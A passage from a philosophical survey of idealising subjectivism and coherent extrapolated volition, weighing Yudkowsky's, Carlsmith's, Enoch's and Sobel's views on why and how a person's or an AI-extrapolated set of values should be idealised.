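His adviser, however, gave the advice as a warning against creating the puppies. Any command to do something can be rephrased as a warning against not doing it. Yudkowsky's rule partly deals with this because it depends on how much of the future the advice would rule out. If Carlsmith has 1,000 possible worlds to choose from, a warning against the puppies rules out one of them, while a warning against everything except the mirrors rules out 999 and should need much stronger support. But the count depends on how you divide up the possibilities, and it isn't obvious how many different worlds contain puppies.

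The rule works better than a veto in the case of the Greeks. Their distant selves could have warned them to stop enslaving people, even though the Greeks couldn't yet explain why they should. Those selves would have found it harder to make the Greeks build schools for everyone, because that is a more specific plan. But even the warning about slavery might have seemed like a sweeping demand to people who could hardly imagine a city without slaves.

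Warnings of regret can also conflict. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been thinking about a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the finished book disappointing and wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Her later self will regret either choice, so a rule of avoiding predictable regret excludes both.

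Yudkowsky doubted the rule almost immediately. In a passage he added to the same essay, he says that requiring so much agreement before large changes could trap people in the programmers' first design. The rule could then preserve the designers' mistakes as well as prevent drift. He therefore came to treat it as a rule that people might choose for the world they live in, and one that belonged in the AI's starting design only if it didn't make better rules too hard to reach.

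### Fixing "right" to the present self

Arbital's answer to the murder pill can also serve as a safeguard, because it ties what is "right" to the person's present way of deciding, not to whatever they would want after taking the pill. Their opinions can still change, since their way of deciding includes being open to arguments they would accept as valid. If such arguments would take Ruth to 1.8 to 1, then that ratio was right by her standards from the start, and she was mistaken to prefer 100 to 1. If she got there only because she was tired of saying no, the later Ruth is like someone who has taken the pill. The theory therefore explains how growth differs from drift, but to find out which has happened to Ruth, somebody still has to decide which of the 200 steps her original self would count as valid.

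The Greeks could have used the same idea. If they had permanently built their opinions into the machine, it would have gone on arranging glorious deaths forever. Arbital suggests that they could instead have started by noticing that people sometimes change their minds and may not be right about everything. They would then have had to turn this into a definite question for the machine to answer, because telling it to do what is "right" would not have been enough.

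Whether idealising the Greeks' values would have freed their slaves depends on what the Greeks counted as a valid argument. A Greek who listened to anyone with a good case might have listened to a slave, but one who thought that only honourable men could argue about justice would not have. A machine that faithfully extrapolated the second Greek's way of deciding might have ignored the slave too.

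## Why a person should accept the idealised verdict

Suppose that, according to an idealisation procedure, Fred would want to sell his house and become a monk after a thousand years of thought. Fred, who likes his house, may reasonably ask why that should matter to him. It may not be enough to answer that he would agree if he had done the thinking. Anna would also agree with the egoist novel if she had read it, and she does not take that as a reason to become an egoist.

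*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, criticises the theory that something is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. If that were true, you could never be mistaken, so you would already be as morally discerning as possible and reflection would be pointless. Idealising leaves room for mistakes, because what a person would think after reflection can differ from what they think now. But this shows only that a theory should allow for mistakes in a person's present views, not that the views they would reach after more thought deserve to correct them.

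### Enoch's challenge

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) compares improving the conditions in which a person forms a desire to making a watch more reliable by charging its battery and having its mechanism cleaned. A watch can be wrong because the time of day does not depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong, and nobody would have that reason to charge it.

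One can set out his argument in steps:

1. Anyone who trusts a person's responses more in some conditions than in others needs a reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason is that the better conditions help the person to detect something that was already true, as a charged battery helps a watch to show the time.
3. According to subjectivists, a person's attitudes make things good for them, so there is no truth about their good that is independent of those attitudes.
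4. Subjectivists therefore can't use the natural reason.
5. The other reasons on offer either fail or bring back a good that does not depend on attitudes.
6. So subjectivists have no reason of their own to idealise.

If this is right, subjectivists can't explain why idealised desires should count, even though counting them gives more believable results than counting all of a person's actual desires. Counting all the actual desires would suit their theory, but it would mean that the empty box was good for Fred.

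The argument depends heavily on step 5, which Enoch supports by examining the alternatives. He rejects the suggestion that believable results are reason enough to idealise. Even granting that the results are correct, he argues, a great many theories could produce them, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Someone who adds "with full information" only to get rid of embarrassing cases has not explained why the theory should include that condition.

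The philosopher David Lewis pointed instead to the way people justify their judgements of value. Someone unsure about moving to the coast tries to imagine living there, and trusts the wish more once they have imagined it well. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that value is there to be found and that imagining vividly helps them find it. If so, the practice rests on a belief that subjectivists reject.

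He concedes that his argument doesn't work against a subjectivist who openly proposes to change the ordinary idea of value, keeping the habit of imagining options well but dropping the belief in independent value that went with it. He doesn't say that such a revision succeeds. As Sobel notes, many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession weakens his conclusion considerably.

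Colour gives some idea of how such a revision might work. Suppose that being red is only a matter of looking red to people. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, yet we still call it white, because we treat daylight as the standard. We can do this without believing that redness exists independently of human vision. But people already agree on daylight, and daylight is good for telling things apart, whereas they have no similar agreement about the conditions in which someone should decide whether to become a monk.

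### An accurate picture of the option

Sobel accepts that, for subjectivists, there is no independent truth about a person's good. But he argues that better conditions can still reveal what an option would be like, which is an ordinary fact.

His example is a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, keep her about equally hungry throughout, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first sample. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that she ought to prefer a particular one. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the flavours.

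He also finds it odd to accuse idealisers of rigging their procedure to get the answers they want. Their critics usually complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted to rig the result would have picked a more predictable procedure.

Sobel starts from the subjectivist idea that getting something benefits you if you want it. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not realise that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. In one sense she wants the marriage, but in another she wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. A desire that survives an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object, so a subjectivist has a reason to give it more weight.

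Sobel also rejects the claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch had argued that only actual desires connect a person's good closely enough to the person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and that it would be very strange to refuse to do so because the resulting desires would be alien. Counting every actual desire would also mean counting those people feel alienated from, such as Fred's hatred of Steve.

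This is a good answer for ice cream, pineapple and marriage, but it supports a thousand years of thinking much less well. Giovanni may see both children and the suit with perfect accuracy and still hold three judgements that conflict. Ruth's picture of her sister may have been as accurate before the 200 cuts as after them. The extra thought changed how much weight she gave to what she saw, and a better view of the options is no reason to prefer the later weights. An accurate picture may also be impossible to get, as Sobel himself had argued about comparing whole lives. He accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide such a picture.

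He mentions another justification and sets it aside. Following Hume, one might say that reason finds out what is true and that desires can't be true or false, so the most rational desires are the ones a person forms with all the facts. This would justify some longer thinking, since people can find truths by working out what follows from their beliefs. But Ruth couldn't work out from it how much her sister should count either.

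*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, begins by pointing out again that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those responses. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. He argues that subjectivism's central idea requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right about the roles, each needs its own answer to Enoch's demand for a reason. A justification for helping Fred see clearly what he already cares about, for example, may not justify giving him new things to care about. Even if subjectivism requires some idealisation, it may not require much.

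### Three ways to choose a procedure

A subjectivist who has a good reason to idealise still has to say which procedure to use, and Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing one. He begins with a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in one place in its memory. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent without changing that line, but they wouldn't need to idealise it to learn what it values, because they could read the line. He assumes that people have nothing like it. A person's beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are mixed together, and the procedure has to turn the mixture into values, so the choice of procedure partly determines the resulting values.

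Designers might look for a procedure they can justify without mentioning the person's attitudes, and full information is the obvious candidate. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Carlsmith also sees some appeal in the thought that a person who has all the facts has nothing more to learn about the world, and the rest is up to them.

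The facts may not settle much of what a person should value, though. If Alfred can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, he can't work it out from all of them either. So designers also require things such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm. Calm would help Ernesto, who is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. But it might also persuade someone who is furious at seeing a colleague bullied that complaining isn't worth the trouble. Carlsmith asks why what people want when calm should count for more than what they want when emotions run high, and no fact about the world settles that question. A designer who requires calm has judged which feelings people should heed, and has built that judgement into a procedure that was supposed to be neutral. Importing standards from science builds in a similar judgement.

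The designers could instead use the procedure that the person actually favours, which seems to fit subjectivism better. Yudkowsky partly does this by asking what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". Under that condition, Fred would lose the hatred that he wishes he did not feel.

But then Fred's views about procedure can't be mistaken, because they set the standard for everything else. This repeats the fault that *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* found in naive relativism, but at the level of procedure. A young man might want to keep the beliefs he has at twenty and never hear another argument against them. His chosen procedure would produce a self who knows very little, and by this rule that self would be his ideal.

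A defender might say that people are already following an implicit plan for working out their values, so the procedure only has to finish carrying it out. Being unsure what you value would then be like being unsure of the answer to a long sum. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a definite plan. There is a fact about what Fred would do in any situation, but calling one of his choices part of his plan and another a lapse is an interpretation, and others may fit just as well.

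One objection is that the young man would not want to fix his beliefs if he were wiser. This suggests using the procedure a person would choose after idealisation, but someone must first specify which idealisation. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. One way to avoid this circularity is to require only that a procedure be self-approving, meaning that a person who had been through it would choose it again.

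Let N(P) be the procedure that Anna would choose after going through procedure P. Then P is self-approving if

N(P) = P.

Suppose her choices would be as follows.

| Procedure P | What Anna cares about afterwards | Procedure she would then choose, N(P) |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet month alone | Helping others | A year of discussion |
| A year of discussion | Helping others | A year of discussion |
| A month in a library | Helping others, and reading bold books | The egoist novel |
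| The egoist novel | Herself | The egoist novel |
| Brainwashing | Paperclips | Brainwashing |

Anna would approve of the process that changed her values whether it was discussion, the novel or the brainwashing, so the test can't distinguish between them. The brainwashed Anna has the clearest reason to approve, because she wants as many paperclips as possible and the brainwashing gave the world another person who makes them.

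### A first procedure that chooses the next

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the circle by starting with a procedure that is merely satisfactory. The programmers need only a way of extrapolating people's wishes that works well enough to answer the question "What procedure would people want instead?" The system can then adopt that procedure, which might not involve extrapolation. He compares this to building an AI that is just good enough to improve its own code.

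The comparison shows that a process can improve itself without starting out perfect. However, programmers can test whether new code solves more problems than the old code. Nobody has a test like that for a new way of extrapolating values, apart from asking people whose values the procedure may be changing.

In Anna's table, where she ends up depends on where she starts. If she begins with a quiet month alone, she moves on to discussion and stays there, while a month in a library leads her to the novel, where she also stays. Both starting points look sensible to her now, and neither end point gives her a reason to leave it.

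Yudkowsky wrote that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different self-consistent results, or all to essentially the same one. The system could survey the possible results to see whether one obviously stood out. If several remained, he would be content with any of them as long as it led to a nice place to live. He allowed that even a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect the outcome.

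He wants the first procedure to avoid choices that nobody could undo, so he would start with a volition extrapolated from humanity as a whole. That volition could later decide to give everyone their own separate extrapolation. If the programmers began with separate extrapolations, no process could change the rules between them, and any mistake in those rules would last forever.

An engineer can reasonably settle for any one of several acceptable results. A subjectivist who says that the result determines what is good for Anna can't, because what is good for her would then depend on whether she happened to start in a library. And if somebody has to judge which results would be nice to live in, Anna the altruist and Anna the egoist will probably disagree.

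### The right answer, or one that people can accept

Yudkowsky has another argument for extrapolation, which doesn't require the result to be uniquely right. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a terrible mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions, and to work out what they would think if they knew more and had matured further alongside everyone else. He expects they would give him the same advice, so he follows it.

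Each side can accept the rule because each expects wiser people to come to share its view. They can't both be right about that, so at least one side would end up with a result that it would now reject. This makes the rule fair for people who don't trust each other, but it doesn't show that the resulting verdict is correct.

In an online discussion of extrapolated volition, one commenter had no objection to extrapolation as a practical aim for a powerful AI, if a lot of people could support it. But the commenter complained that Yudkowsky and others tend to treat the outcome as privileged. Most people would agree that their moral views should be consistent and are sounder after more thought and a good night's sleep. Most would also say that torturing their family is wrong, and few would rank this below consistency. So ordinary moral opinion does not give reflection a special status. It would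 be circular to reply that people would grant it that status if they reflected more, because this assumes that their reflected opinion is the one that counts.

A defender of extrapolation replied that it doesn't have to treat consistency as decisive. A person could list all the changes they might make to their beliefs and their brain, and start with those that seem good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep. They could then work slowly down the list and reject any clever argument that led to a horrifying conclusion. The defender still expected them to end up extremely far from where they began.

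The early steps on such a list are hard to object to, and refusing to follow arguments to horrifying conclusions seems sensible. But what counts as horrifying and which changes look safe depend on the person's present views, so this approach is a careful version of choosing the procedure by the person's actual attitudes. It could still lead them through a long series of small changes like Ruth's.

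The two also disagreed about whether it makes sense to talk of the future's potential value, as though humanity had a single scale for measuring it. The defender thought that things can get better or worse for humanity as a whole, even if people's values never converge much, because the world is so far from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody could get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. This is persuasive as long as everyone can gain, but like the agreement between the Freds who weigh liberty and equality differently, it rules out some bad outcomes without ranking the rest. That much agreement supports extrapolation as a workable aim, but it doesn't establish a single scale of value.

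Another commenter argued that reflection gets its authority from the person who sets it up. Fred's present wants are not his final word, because he endorses reaching a more considered judgement. But nobody, including a superintelligence, may declare that he "really" prefers something that conflicts with the process he would define for himself. The commenter admitted that this is somewhat circular, since it helps to know what you want before you design a way to find out.

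### Four ways to take an unwelcome verdict

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the cruel villain of the Harry Potter books. If the procedure did produce this result, how he should respond would depend on what authority the verdict has.

If the verdict constitutes his good, then a life of cruelty is good for him, and his horror at it is a mistake, like Fred's choice of box A. He can question whether somebody chose the wrong procedure or ran it badly, but once he accepts the procedure, he has no other grounds for rejecting the verdict. This position therefore depends most heavily on finding a procedure with a special claim to be the right one, and all three ways of choosing it have problems.

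If the verdict is only evidence of his good, he can weigh it against what he already believes. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that a cruel life would be good for him, and that the procedure answers such questions correctly nine times in ten, whichever answer is true. After the verdict, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

He should take the possibility more seriously than before but still think it very unlikely. If he had instead asked whether to live by the sea, with no initial opinion, the same procedure would have raised his confidence from 50% to 90%. So strong evidence can settle an open question without overturning a firm conviction. But this position requires a fact about his good that doesn't depend on the verdict, and some reason to believe the figure of nine in ten.

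The friend could also treat the idealised self as an adviser and decide how far to trust it. This doesn't require an independent truth about value. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that is no cleverer than he is, but has unlimited patience, can visit any time or place, and can replay events to see how they would have gone if he had acted differently. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting it copy itself, alter its mind and build a civilisation, and he trusts the ghosts less as they become stranger. In his case, an adviser with more powers can have less authority, because he understands the ordinary ghost and knows what it cares about. The drawback of treating the verdict as advice is that the friend has to decide how much weight to give it, and the theory of idealisation doesn't specify how much.

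Carlsmith goes further and argues that people must partly create their values by choosing. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information. Now imagine you have full information and are wondering what to do. The rule is to do whatever you would do in this situation, but you are already in it and trying to work out what that is. Someone who only tries to match a standard can go round this circle indefinitely. At some point a person has to decide, and Carlsmith thinks this happens throughout reflection as well as at the end. He therefore thinks idealising subjectivism needs to be more like existentialism than its supporters tend to admit. On this view, Carlsmith's friend can reject his Voldemort self even if every procedure leads to it. He would become cruel in certain conditions, but that is one more fact about him that he has to decide how to respond to.

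The argument shows that the rule can't guide someone who is already fully informed. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is less of a problem for theories based on desires, since people often just find themselves having desires. The argument also doesn't show that the rest of us, who are badly informed, should ignore what a better-informed self would decide. If there is no standard for judging a choice, it may seem no better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith has no complete answer to this, but he points out that the person isn't indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. One reader thought the worry was misplaced, because everyone's first desires and instincts are arbitrary and people have nothing else to start from.

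Some people argue that it is safest to defer to reflection even without knowing whether it converges. They reason that you lose something by keeping your present values if different procedures would all lead to the same values, and that you lose nothing by deferring if they would not, because all the outcomes are then equally good. Another of Carlsmith's readers replied that this is true only of people whose values are still unformed, because a person with firm convictions might give up something they think worth fighting for and get a fairly arbitrary result. The reader concluded that reflection matters to people in proportion to how likely they think it is to change their minds. By that measure, it hardly matters to the Montague who is certain on the first morning that he wants revenge.
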